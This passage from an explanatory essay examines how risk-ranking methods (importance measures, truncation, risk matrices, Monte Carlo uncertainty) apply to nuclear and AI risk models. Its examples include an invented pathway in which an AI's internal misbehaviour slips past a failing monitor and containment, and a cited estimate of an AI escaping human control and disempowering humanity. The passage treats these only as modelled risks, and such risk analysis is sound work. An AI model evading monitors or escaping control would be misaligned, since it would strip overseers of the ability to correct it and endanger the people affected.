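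Percentage limits also depend on an accurate total. In the invented model, 1% of the true total is 0.000016 a year, but after the analyst triples pathway C's inputs, 1% of the new total is 0.000068. Overly cautious estimates of internal misbehaviour would therefore let the developer drop misuse scenarios about four times as large as before.

### Cut-offs inside the calculation

A large fault tree produces more pathways than a computer can list, so the software discards every pathway with a probability below a chosen cut-off. Analysts call this truncation, and nobody looks at the discarded pathways individually. In *Can We Trust PSA?*, Epstein and Rauzy give an example in which the software keeps a thousand pathways with a probability of one in a billion each and discards a million that are each a hundred times less likely. The discarded pathways add up to ten times as much risk as the ones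 it kept.

Truncation can also distort the ranking even when the total is nearly right. Suppose the invented model had one more pathway, in which a single software fault disables both the monitor and the containment. If the fault has a probability of 0.0001, the pathway has an annual probability of 0.02 × 0.0001 = 0.000002, or about 0.1% of the total. The fault would be the least important factor in the model by FV. But its RAW would be about 13.4, the same as for the monitor and the containment failing together, and only theft of the weights would have a higher RAW. A cut-off at 1% of the total would therefore remove the second-ranked factor by RAW while leaving the FV ranking almost unchanged.

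Choi and Cho, in *Evaluation of Truncation Error in Minimal Cut Set-Based Fault Tree Analysis*, measured the same effect in a fault tree with 677 basic events. A cut-off of one in 100 million left 230 pathways, compared with about 103,000 at the lowest cut-off they tried. Those 230 pathways still accounted for about 99% of the total probability. Choi and Cho then used 100 million random trials to estimate what the missing pathways would add to the importance scores. The FVs below are derived from a related measure they report, risk reduction worth, which is the present total divided by what the total would be if the event were impossible.

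| Event | Probability | FV with cut-off | FV corrected | RAW with cut-off | RAW corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 94 | 0.00741 | 6.1% | 6.2% | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| 93 | 0.00741 | 5.9% | 6.0% | 8.9 | 9.0 |
| 242 | 0.0012 | 0.86% | 0.96% | 8.2 | 9.0 |
| 345 | 0.00034 | 0.25% | 0.34% | 8.5 | 11.1 |

The order by FV is the same before and after the correction. By RAW, event 345 moves from third place to first.

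The identity RAW = 1 + FV × (1/X − 1) explains the difference. For any one event, truncation lowers FV and RAW − 1 by the same proportion, and for event 345 both rise by roughly a third once corrected. Its FV was so low that this rise does not change the FV ranking. But because the event is so improbable, the identity multiplies FV by about 2,940, so the missing 0.09 percentage points of FV lower RAW by 2.6. The same error in FV causes a larger error in RAW when the event is rarer, so rare events need the most care.

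These four events were among the six whose risk reduction worth changed most, so the table shows some of the worst cases. Other work suggests the problem extends beyond this fault tree. Jung, Yang and Ha (2004), in *Development of Measures for the Truncation Uncertainty in Fault Tree Analysis*, found that looser cut-offs led to significant underestimates of RAW in a model of the Ulchin plant in South Korea. By their stricter measure, keeping the error in the total below 1% required a cut-off of less than one in 10 trillion.

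Leaving out small contributors can also change FV rankings. In *Incorporation of Truncation Errors in Auxiliary Feed Water System PSA by CUTREE*, Lee and Cho (2009) found that some events changed rank on both measures when they accounted for the missing pathways. Epstein and Rauzy compared the usual method with an exact calculation for 181 accident sequences and found that the usual method was wrong in a significant proportion of cases. It distorted component rankings less than it distorted sequence frequencies. However, they tested truncation together with two other approximations, and they warned against drawing firm conclusions from one model.

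The simplest remedy is to set the event's probability to 1 and solve the whole model again, so that pathways containing it are no longer dropped as too improbable. Weglian (2026), in *Cut Set Analysis*, says this may be necessary for accurate RAW and Birnbaum scores, especially for low-probability events. Duflot, Bérenguer and colleagues (2009), in *A min cut-set-wise truncation procedure for importance measures computation*, designed a cut-off for importance measures. On a full model of a French reactor, it achieved the same accuracy with far fewer pathways.

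### WASH-1400 and Three Mile Island

The first large PRA of nuclear power plants was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually called WASH-1400. Until then, American reactor safety had relied on a conservative, qualitative approach built around "design basis" accidents, which a plant must be able to withstand. A major concern was the rupture of a large cooling pipe, and the government had planned a test reactor in Idaho to study that accident.

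According to an NRC history, WASH-1400 identified small losses of coolant and operator errors as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and believed that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. Extracts in *Reports Summary Wash 1400* show that the group also credited the study with mapping many accident sequences. The NRC's commissioners accepted the criticism and told their staff to be careful with PRA. One senior official later recalled a chilling effect on the staff.

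Two months later, in March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, causing a small loss of coolant. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water, and part of the core melted. The commissions that investigated the accident called for more use of risk assessment.

The episode is decent evidence that a model can be badly wrong about how often accidents happen and still be useful for predicting what kinds to expect. It also supports including many kinds of accident in the model, because if the analysts had kept only the largest pipe breaks, better failure data would not have brought the small ones back.

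The accident is weak evidence that WASH-1400 ranked the contributors correctly, because a single accident that matches two of the study's significant contributors can't confirm their order. The finding had also been available for more than three years and did not prevent the accident. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* warns that PRA's history looks more inevitable than it was because the story ended well for PRA.

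### What SaferAI's selection rules could hide

AI risk models are too small to need software cut-offs, but modelers do the equivalent by hand when they choose which scenarios to build. The clearest published account of such choices is *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. It classifies cyberattacks by attacker, target and type of attack, and counts 560 possible combinations in its example.

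In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They favoured attacks that had been common and removed those that were unrealistic, those that nearly duplicated others, and those where they expected AI to provide negligible uplift. Cybersecurity experts helped them refine the list.

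None of these rules selects scenarios by expected harm, and none limits the total left out, as the 5% limit does. A rare but enormously damaging attack could fail the test of past prevalence and still account for a large share of the expected harm. The nine scenarios may well cover most of the harm, since each represents a broad type of attack, but that doesn't follow from the selection rules.

The realism rule also excludes attacks that AI might make realistic. For example, it leaves out amateurs attacking critical infrastructure because they generally lack the ability. Murray and colleagues recognise that an attack that does not happen today has a baseline of zero attackers, which leaves no past figure to scale up. They partly compensate by modelling ransomware and infrastructure attacks in pairs, one against a small target and one against a large one, to see whether AI lets attackers move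 on to larger targets.

Selecting scenarios for expected uplift makes sense in a study of how much risk AI adds, but it relies on a guess about the quantity the study is meant to estimate. Two of the nine finished models showed no increase in total risk from the AI systems of the time, so the guess was apparently too high in those cases. Nobody can say how often it was too low, because the scenarios that were screened out were never modeled.

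Removing duplicate scenarios is harmless if their frequencies are added to that of the scenario that remains. Drouin and colleagues require this for bounding calculations. If one pipe break represents a whole range of breaks, the analyst must use the frequency of the whole range. An AI scenario that represents ten similar attacks but is assigned the frequency of only one will rank too low.

SaferAI's rules for modelling attack steps can also hide which steps AI helps with. The cyber models use the 14 "tactics" of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do, such as gaining initial access or stealing data. Murray and colleagues leave out a tactic if failing at it would not clearly defeat the attack. In some models they set the success rate of reconnaissance (studying the target) and resource development (preparing tools and accounts) to 100%, reasoning that an attack cannot begin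 without them. They expect AI to help with both, and count that help as a higher chance of success in other steps. This avoids double-counting, but any ranking of steps by uplift from such a model will show zero uplift for reconnaissance and include its gains under other steps.

They also don't divide a tactic into specific techniques if it nearly always succeeds, because the extra detail would hardly change the results. This is correct for estimating AI uplift, since raising a step's success rate from 95% to 100% makes the attack only about 5% more likely to succeed. But it is the wrong test for defence, because halving the success rate of that step would halve the success rate of the whole attack. A defender deciding where to intervene might therefore want much more detail on these steps than the model provides.

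However, adding detail can also leave out contributors. An expert asked whether a state's hackers would get into a network can consider everything that might work, including methods nobody has listed. If the analyst instead asks about a set of specific techniques, the estimate omits any method outside that set. The methodology paper acknowledges that splitting a step inevitably misses some real possibilities, and recommends against it where the choice of parts would introduce more error than it removes. An undivided step can therefore be more complete than a detailed one, though it shows less about where the risk comes from.

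### Known and unknown omissions

Drouin and colleagues divide the gaps in a risk model into those the analysts know about and those they don't. A known gap may be a missing earthquake model, or fires caused by earthquakes that the analysts left out because they lacked the resources. Analysts can often put an upper limit on the risk from a known gap, or restrict a decision to matters the gap does not affect. They also have to check old reasons for leaving something out against each new decision. If they ignored tornadoes because of a barrier, for example, that reason does not hold while workers have the barrier moved out of the way.

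Many gaps in public AI risk models are known. Touzet and colleagues observe that published scenarios tend to cover one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and usually only part of the route from hazard to harm. A model of cyberattacks may show which cyber scenario ranks first, but not whether cyberattacks matter more than biological attacks. The SaferAI cyber team describes entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack as unknown unknowns and says that modelling them would take a different approach from its own.

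An unknown omission does not always change the order of the known factors. Suppose the developer in the invented model did not think of a fourth pathway with an annual probability of 0.0004, which brings the true total to 0.002. If this pathway shares no factors with the other three, every FV in the model is a quarter too high, but the known factors are still in the correct order.

If the omitted pathway also depends on the monitor missing something, leaving it out reverses the ranking of the monitor and theft. The monitor's true FV is 0.30 and theft's is 0.20, but the three-pathway model gives 0.125 and 0.25. A bounding calculation can't help, because the developer has nothing to put a bound on. For such omissions, Drouin and colleagues use safety margins. Their wider treatment of incompleteness includes monitoring and correcting problems as they appear.

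## Can scores and bands identify the largest risks?

Many organisations rate each risk from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for severity, instead of estimating its probability. These levels are ordinal, meaning they show which of two risks is higher but not by how much. A risk matrix is a table of likelihood levels against severity levels, where each cell has a priority such as low, medium or high. Some analysts instead multiply the two levels and sort risks by the product. According to Pickering, in *Risk matrices*, people use matrices to rank risks, to justify actions and to show that a control has worked.

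### Ties and reversals

Suppose the developer in the invented model defines each level as a band, or range of values. A value on a boundary goes in the higher band.

| Level | Annual probability | Harm if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | below 0.0001 | below $1 million |
| 2 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | $1 million to $10 million |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.01 | $10 million to $100 million |
| 4 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $100 million to $1 billion |
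| 5 | 0.1 or more | $1 billion or more |

Stolen weights (0.0004 a year) and internal misbehaviour (0.0002) both have likelihood level 2. If stolen weights would cause $50 billion in harm and misbehaviour $1 billion, both also have severity level 5. They share a cell and a score of 10, but their expected harms are $20 million and $200,000 a year, a hundredfold difference. Much of that difference arises because the top severity band has no upper limit. But even when both bands are closed, expected harm can vary almost a hundredfold within a cell, because likelihood and severity can each vary nearly tenfold.

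Scores can also rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose instead that misuse would cost $10 million and has an annual probability of 0.001, while stolen weights would cost $900 million and have an annual probability of 0.0004. Misuse scores 3 × 3 = 9, and stolen weights score 2 × 4 = 8. Yet the expected harm is $10,000 a year from misuse and $360,000 a year from stolen weights, which is 36 times as much.

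Multiplying the levels causes part of the error. Each level stands for values ten times as high as the one below, so the levels behave like logarithms, and adding them corresponds to multiplying the underlying quantities. Adding gives both risks a score of 6, which at least ties them instead of putting them in the wrong order.

Except at the open-ended levels, a sum of s means an expected harm between 10^(s−2) and 10^s dollars a year. Two risks whose sums differ by 2 or more are therefore in the right order, provided that the analyst chose the right bands. If the sums differ by 1, the lower-scoring risk can still be almost ten times as large as the higher-scoring one.

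Scores can also jump when an estimate crosses a band boundary, yet stay the same when it changes much more within a band. If the estimate for misuse fell by 1%, from 0.001 to 0.00099, its multiplied score would drop from 9 to 6. But a control that halved the probability of harm from stolen weights would not change that pathway's score, so the matrix could not show that the control had worked.

### What Cox proved

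The best-known criticism is by the risk analyst Tony Cox. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) takes frequency times severity as the true size of a risk and works out what a matrix must look like to agree with it. The main requirement, "weak consistency", is only that every risk in the top category be larger than every risk in the bottom category. The categories in between may contain errors. Cox also requires that a small rise in frequency and severity never move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top, and that the matrix rate its cells consistently with one another.

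Under these conditions, every cell in the lowest-frequency column and the lowest-severity row must have the lowest rating, and no cell in the next column or row can have the top rating. Both scales start at zero, so a cell in the lowest-severity row includes risks with almost no severity. These are tiny however often they occur, so the cell can't have the top rating. The cell above it can't have the top rating either, because risks just either side of their shared edge are almost the same size, and two such risks can't have the lowest and top ratings.

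A three-by-three matrix can therefore have only one top-rated cell. A consistent matrix also has to give every catastrophe in the lowest frequency band the same rating as the most trivial risks. Anyone worried about rare catastrophes will find that unacceptable, but giving those cells the top rating means some smaller risks will be rated above larger ones. The rule is less strict if the lowest bands start above zero, for example at one chance in 10,000.

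Eight to Late's blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) says the theorem shows that matrix categories are internally inconsistent. This overstates the result, since some matrices meet Cox's conditions.

Cox also found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A two-by-two matrix shows why the figure is so low. If risks are spread evenly over its four cells, a random pair has one risk in the low-low cell and the other in the high-high cell only one time in eight. Most other pairs share a rating or could rank in either order.

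Risk matrices perform worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that more frequent risks tend to be less severe. In Cox's example, both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5, and every risk lies on the line frequency = 0.75 − severity. Risks with both values below 0.5 are rated low, and their size (frequency times severity) is between 0.125 and 0.141. Risks with one value above 0.5 are rated medium, but their size is below 0.125. Every low-rated risk is therefore larger than every medium-rated one, so tossing a coin to choose between them would work better than using the matrix.

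A risk matrix can easily identify the largest risks when frequency and severity rise together, because both levels are highest for the same risks. When one rises as the other falls, the products of frequency and severity can be close together, and the ratings depend mostly on where the boundaries between levels are. The reversal between misuse and stolen weights was an example, since misuse was more likely but less harmful. The same pattern would appear in any list of AI risks that ran from frequent minor harms to rare disasters.

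Reversals also occur with risk matrices used in practice. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, a 2021 paper, repeats an example from Cox in which the categories of a US military standard rank two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

### The case for matrices

Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept the mathematics but dispute how much it matters. Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, says that matrices keep workshops on track and promote discussion, which can be more useful than the rating. Cox's theorem doesn't contradict either benefit, because neither requires a correct ranking. But Talbot also says that matrices focus decision-makers on the highest-priority risks, and the theorem puts that use in doubt.

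In another article, Talbot argues that critics study the matrix in isolation from its inputs, and compares this to a laboratory test of a drug's lethal dose, which doesn't reflect how people use the drug. This is a fair reply to the 10% figure and the worst case, since both depend on how the risks are spread across the matrix. If an organisation's risks differ by factors of a thousand or more, coarse bands are enough to sort most of them. It is a weaker reply to the hundredfold range within a cell, because the matrix removes those differences even when its inputs are perfect.

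### Bands in the PRA for AI framework

Bands distort comparisons between risks less if the analyst keeps their numerical limits instead of turning them into scores. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that advanced AI has too little history for precise probabilities. Their framework therefore has assessors estimate likelihood and severity in coarse numerical bands, such as orders of magnitude.

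The assessor starts with a taxonomy that covers a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its "affordances" (the tools, access and surroundings that let it act) and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor uses this taxonomy to develop scenarios in which a feature of the system leads to a harm. The assessor then chooses severity and likelihood levels with the help of reference tables that give concrete examples, and records the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook aggregates the risk estimates from all the scenarios into a report card. Assessors can also regroup the scenarios so that different readers see the categories relevant to them.

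With numerical bands, an assessor can see when two scenarios can't be ranked. For example, a scenario with an annual probability of 0.001 to 0.01 and a harm of $10 million to $100 million has an expected harm of $10,000 to $1 million a year. Another scenario clearly ranks higher if its whole range is above $1 million, but the bands alone can't settle the order if the ranges overlap.

Ranking whole categories on the report card is more error-prone. Assessors use the taxonomy to sample hazards rather than list them all, and Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately allow its categories to overlap. Ten scenarios in one tenfold band add up to roughly as much as one scenario in the band above. A category could therefore rank higher because assessors wrote more scenarios for it, or because the same harm appears in several of those scenarios.

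The framework's "bottleneck analysis" needs similar care. The assessor imagines one aspect of the system at its highest plausible level, holds the others fixed and asks what harm becomes possible. This is a good way to find hazards, but it shows how bad things could get rather than where most of today's risk comes from, so a ranking based on it would be closer to RAW than to FV.

Wisakanto and colleagues openly choose breadth over precision, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is sensible when the main danger is leaving something out. They criticise AI developers' safety policies for sorting complex risks into overly simple categories. The bands they use themselves are also coarse, but the numerical limits and written reasoning make them easier to challenge.

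### The MIT-led ranking of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used severity levels to rank 24 kinds of AI risk. The team, based at MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

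Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years without further AI-specific safeguards. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Cox pointed out that nobody can objectively assign an uncertain outcome to a single severity category, and this method avoids that problem.

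The ranking uses each risk's mean severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that this is an average of the level numbers, weighted by the points experts gave them. The five leading risks were:

| Risk | Experts claiming expertise | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
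| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power centralization | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The mean severities of the first- and fifth-ranked risks differ by only 0.05. False information would have tied for first if the average expert had moved 5 of its 100 points up by one level. The mean severities are therefore not useful for ranking risks within the top five.

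The chances of catastrophe differ more. All five intervals overlap, but two risks can still differ when their intervals overlap. As a rough check, if the sampling errors were independent, the gap of 8.7 percentage points between dangerous capabilities and false information would have a 95% interval of about 2 to 15 points, so the panel probably did consider catastrophe more likely from dangerous capabilities than from false information. The half-point gap between dangerous capabilities and weapons is too small to rank them. These intervals describe how far the panel's average might move with a different sample of similar experts, and the whole panel could still be wrong.

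Mean severity is also a poor substitute for expected harm. A risk certain to cause substantial harm, which the study defines as $1 million to $100 million in financial terms, has a mean severity of 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm. The expected loss is at most $100 million for the first risk and at least $50 billion for the second. Dangerous capabilities and false information have almost the same mean severity, but the panel judged catastrophe about 1.7 times as likely for dangerous capabilities.

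Ranking risks by the chance of catastrophe puts everything from a million deaths to human extinction in the same top level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their examples of catastrophic harm may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that small changes to these definitions could move some risks across the 10% line. The panel put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more, but the interval for false information, one of the top five, extends below that line.

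The categories also make it harder to identify the largest risks. MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest applicable level when a risk could cause several types of harm, so a broadly defined risk has more ways to score highly. Categories can also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Peter Slattery, one of the study's researchers, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that competitive dynamics is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". In a risk decomposition, it would raise the probability of several pathways, so its harm would already be included in theirs.

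Different groups of experts also rated different risks, from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so a gap between two risks may partly reflect who rated them. All participants were also asked to pick their three greatest concerns from the full list. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%), and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this question but twentieth by severity.

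Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization, and dangerous capabilities are in the top five on both lists. All three stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe when experts assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards, while competitive dynamics fell to 7%. Environmental harm, outside the top five by severity, was at 12% under that assumption, the same as dangerous capabilities and weapons. The study gives reasonable support for treating the three risks in both top fives as a leading group in this panel's judgement, but not for ranking them against each other.

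## How much of a ranking survives uncertainty in the inputs?

The intervals around the MIT panel's ratings overlapped too much to rank its leading risks. A risk decomposition can have the same problem, though its uncertainty comes from the inputs. An analyst who can quantify the uncertainty in each input can calculate how often the ranking would change.

The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives each input a probability distribution instead of a single value. A computer then draws one value for every input, calculates the total risk and every importance measure, and ranks the risk factors. It repeats this thousands of times. If theft of the weights ranks above the failing safeguard in 7,000 of 10,000 draws, the analyst should be 70% confident that theft is more important. This figure reflects the analyst's knowledge of the inputs, so its accuracy depends on the distributions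 chosen for them.

### How often two pathways swap places

For two pathways a formula can replace the simulation. Analysts often describe a small, uncertain probability with a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a normal distribution. They give its width as an error factor, the 95th percentile divided by the median. With a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 10, there is a 5% chance that the true value is above 0.01 and a 5% chance that it is below 0.0001. The standard deviation of the logarithm is:

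σ = ln(error factor) / 1.645

If two pathways have independent lognormal distributions with medians m₁ and m₂, and m₁ is the larger, the probability that the second pathway is really the more likely one is:

Φ(−ln(m₁/m₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Suppose the pathway probabilities in the invented model are medians instead of true values. The median for misuse (A) is 2.5 times that for harm from stolen weights (B). With error factors of 10, σ is 1.40 for each pathway and the formula gives Φ(−0.46), or about 32%. With error factors of 3, it gives about 17%.

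| Outcome | Error factors of 3 | Error factors of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B is really larger than A | 17% | 32% |
| C is really larger than B | 23% | 36% |
| C is really larger than A | 4% | 21% |
| A ranks first | 81% | 59% |
| The whole order A, B, C is right | 61% | 37% |

(The last two rows involve all three pathways at once, so they need a simulation or a numerical integral.)

With error factors of 10, misuse is still the pathway most likely to rank first, but the complete order is more likely to be wrong than right. An analyst can be 95% sure of the order of two pathways with the same error factor only if the ratio of their medians is at least that error factor raised to the power √2, which is 4.7 for error factors of 3 and 26 for error factors of 10.

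An error factor of 10 for a whole pathway is easy to reach. If a pathway has three independent steps, each with an error factor of only 3.8, their product has an error factor of 10. (The lognormal suits small probabilities. A median of 0.20 with an error factor of 10 would put the 95th percentile at 2, so large probabilities need a distribution that stops at 1.)

The formula treats the two uncertainties as independent. An unknown that affects both pathways in the same direction, such as the number of capable attackers, partly cancels out of the comparison. With error factors of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 between the two logarithms, the chance that B is really larger than A falls from 32% to 26%.

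The error factor is often a guess too. Zio and Pedroni (2013), in *Uncertainty propagation and importance measure assessment*, use probability distributions for inputs with enough data and possibility distributions for inputs known only from imprecise expert judgement. Possibility distributions don't require the analyst to commit to one set of probabilities. A cruder way to show this uncertainty is to report a range. An analyst who can't choose between error factors of 3 and 10 can say that the chance of a reversal between A and B is between 17% and 32%.

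One way to turn pairwise probabilities into a ranking is to call two pathways tied if the chance that one outranks the other is between, say, 30% and 70%. With error factors of 10, this rule ties A with B (68%) and B with C (64%), but puts A above C (79%). An ordinary list can't show all three results, so the analyst has to report the pairs or treat all three pathways as one group. With error factors of 3, the rule gives the original order. The analyst also chooses the width of the band, and a band of 40% to 60% would have produced no ties in either case.

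### When medians and means disagree

A lognormal distribution has a long upper tail, which pulls its mean above its median. The mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), so it grows with uncertainty even when the median stays the same.

Suppose the median estimates are 0.001 for misuse and 0.0004 for stolen weights. The developer has plenty of data on misuse, so that estimate has an error factor of 3. Nobody has much data on theft, so the estimate for stolen weights has an error factor of 15.

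| | Median | Error factor | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: misuse | 0.001 | 3 | 0.00125 |
| B: stolen weights | 0.0004 | 15 | 0.00155 |

Misuse ranks first by median, but stolen weights rank first by mean. Misuse is the larger of the two in about 70% of draws, consistent with the median ranking. In the other 30%, stolen weights can be larger by a wide margin, which raises their mean.

The mean is the right number for comparing expected harm. If two safeguards are equal in cost and effectiveness, the one that addresses the pathway with the higher mean will prevent more harm on average. Drouin and colleagues say the NRC also prefers means because most of its risk limits are expressed as means, and because a mean takes some account of the uncertainty in the distribution. They cite a 1997 NRC paper which found that the mean in a typical PRA was around the 70th to 80th percentile. The mean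 of a lognormal with an error factor of 10 is at the 76th percentile.

The mean depends on the tail, which is usually the least known part of the distribution. In the example, the two means are equal if stolen weights have an error factor of 12. An analyst who used 10 would rank misuse first, and one who used 15 would rank stolen weights first. Few people could justify choosing one number over the other. A decision-maker who sees only the two means cannot tell that their order depends on this choice.

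### A reactor model with 44 events

Lambert, one of the developers of importance measures, recommended in 1975 that software calculate the spread in importance rankings. Modarres and Agarwal introduced the first systematic method in 1996. They recalculated the importance measures in every Monte Carlo draw and recorded how much the values varied.

Emanuele Borgonovo extended this work in *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model*, adding a table of the probability that each event outranks each of the others. The test case was a large loss of coolant at the Advanced Test Reactor, a research reactor in Idaho. After such an accident, the core is damaged if the rapid shutdown system fails, or if shutdown works but the emergency water supply fails. The model has 44 basic events and 289 minimal cut sets. Borgonovo gave every basic event an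 error factor of 10 and drew 4,096 sets of inputs.

The RAW ranking was stable at the top and bottom. The events that tied for first with point estimates were first in every draw, and the lowest-ranked events never rose above any others. In the middle, however, one group of events had a 30% chance of overtaking a group ranked above it.

No event's FV rank was certain. The top-ranked event had a 28% to 46% chance of ranking below each of six others. Ranks were less certain further down the list, especially from about the seventh event onwards. One event ranked several places above another on point estimates but came out ahead of it in only 49% of draws.

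Nuclear safety rankings are often used to classify events, so Borgonovo also sorted the events into classes, with cut-offs of 10 for RAW and 0.05 for FV. Four events stayed in the same class in every draw. Eight most probably belonged in a different class from the one their point estimates gave, always a less significant one.

One of the eight, for example, had a point-estimate FV of 0.062, above the cut-off of 0.05, but its FV was below the cut-off in 73% of draws. The gap between mean and median probably explains much of this. A lognormal input with an error factor of 10 is below its mean 76% of the time, so a model calculated with means will put some events above a cut-off that they don't reach in most draws.

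The point estimates may still have been right to put those events in the higher class. When Borgonovo sorted the events by their average FV and RAW over all the draws, the classes were the same as with point estimates except that two events changed places. When distributions are skewed, an event's most likely class can differ from the class its average importance would put it in.

Borgonovo then repeated the analysis for the model's 31 underlying parameters, such as a failure rate shared by several identical pumps, using FV and a different second measure. This time, seven parameters most probably belonged in a more significant class than their point estimates indicated. Uncertainty can therefore move items in either direction, so an analyst can't correct for it by shifting everything down.

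### Why the top RAW scores didn't move

In any one draw, RAW divides by the same present total risk for every event, so the RAW ranking depends only on what the total risk would be if each event were certain. That figure doesn't depend on the event's own probability, so uncertainty about that probability can't affect the event's RAW rank, though it fully affects its FV rank.

The model's logic can also fix the order. The events in Borgonovo's top group are connected by an OR gate, so they tie on RAW in every draw, like the pipe, valve and pump of the water line. If an event causes the harm by itself, the total risk given that event is 1 whatever the other inputs are, so no other event can outrank it on RAW.

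This protection comes from large differences in structure, so using RAW helps little in a model without them. In the invented AI model, no single event is enough to cause harm. If every step has an independent error factor of 3, the top two events by RAW, theft and the failing safeguard, swap places in about 27% of draws. The FV ranking of misuse and stolen weights is about as stable, reversing in about 27% of draws.

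A stable RAW ranking can still be unhelpful. It may show with near certainty that a defence is the only barrier to some harm, but not whether that defence fails once in ten years or once in ten thousand.

### One unknown behind several inputs

Analysts often estimate several inputs from the same evidence. If a plant has two valves of the same type, analysts estimate both failure probabilities from the same records, so if the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for the other. Nuclear analysts call this link a state-of-knowledge correlation.

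This raises the average risk. Suppose that both valves must fail, and that each fails with the same unknown probability X. The chance that both fail is X², and its mean is:

mean of X² = (mean of X)² + variance of X

Multiplying the two means gives only the first term. In an example from Drouin and colleagues, X has a mean of 0.0015. Multiplying the means gives about 0.0000023 for both valves failing, but the correct mean is 0.000006, 2.7 times as high. The variance of the result is about 50 times as high. The gap grows with the uncertainty in X and with the number of similar parts in the pathway. For lognormal inputs with an error factor of 3, the correct mean is about 1.6 times the product of the means for two parts and 3.8 times for three.

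Shared uncertainty changes rankings as well as the total, because pathways with several similar parts get the largest increase. It can also lead software to discard pathways that it should keep. Suppose an accident requires both valves to fail after an event that happens three times in 10,000 years. Multiplying the means gives 0.7 accidents per billion years, so a cut-off of one per billion years removes the pathway, even though the correct mean is 1.8.

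The simple remedy in a simulation is to pick one value for X in each draw and use it for every valve of that type, rather than picking a new value for each valve. But this can't restore pathways that the software has already discarded.

In *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, Borgonovo and Smith measured how input uncertainty affects a ranking, using a model of a NASA lunar mission with 872 basic events. They calculated a version of risk achievement worth (RAW) from averages, dividing the mean risk if an event happens by the mean overall risk. They proved that this equals ordinary RAW if each uncertain parameter affects only one input, the uncertainties are independent, and each point estimate is a mean. Under those conditions, analysts who want a ranking by averages can use the point-estimate RAW ranking without running a simulation.

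When Borgonovo and Smith drew every input independently, the two versions agreed apart from small sampling errors. When they took shared uncertainty into account, one event's score rose from 10.6 to 15.9 while another's fell slightly. Of the 872 events, 479 had no effect on the risk, and the 51 that would each end the mission by themselves stayed tied for first place. Of the remaining 342, 322 changed rank, by 13 places on average.

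The two rankings still agreed closely overall, with a correlation of 0.97, and ignoring shared uncertainty would not have changed which parts were identified as most critical. This was because the spacecraft has so many single points of failure. Weight limits leave little room for backup systems, which Borgonovo and Smith contrast with the far greater redundancy in nuclear reactors. In a system that relies on several layers of defence, fewer events are guaranteed to rank at the top.

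### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

The same issues arose in 2022, when Bates estimated the risk of an AI system escaping human control and permanently disempowering humanity in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Bates broke this risk into six steps and asked 42 people for the probability of each. Multiplying the typical answers gave 18.7%. Bates then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts, choosing one respondent's answer at random for each step. About half were below 3%, and Bates's headline figure was 1.6%.

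The essay was an entry in a Future Fund contest, and Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) lists Bates among the winners of a later one. Bates correctly noted that a product of several uncertain probabilities is small if any one of them is small, so a moderate average can come from many low values and a few very high ones.

The headline figure was more doubtful because it was a geometric mean of the odds, which gives very low forecasts much more weight than an ordinary mean does. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 forecasts was about 9.6%, which is more relevant to expected harm.

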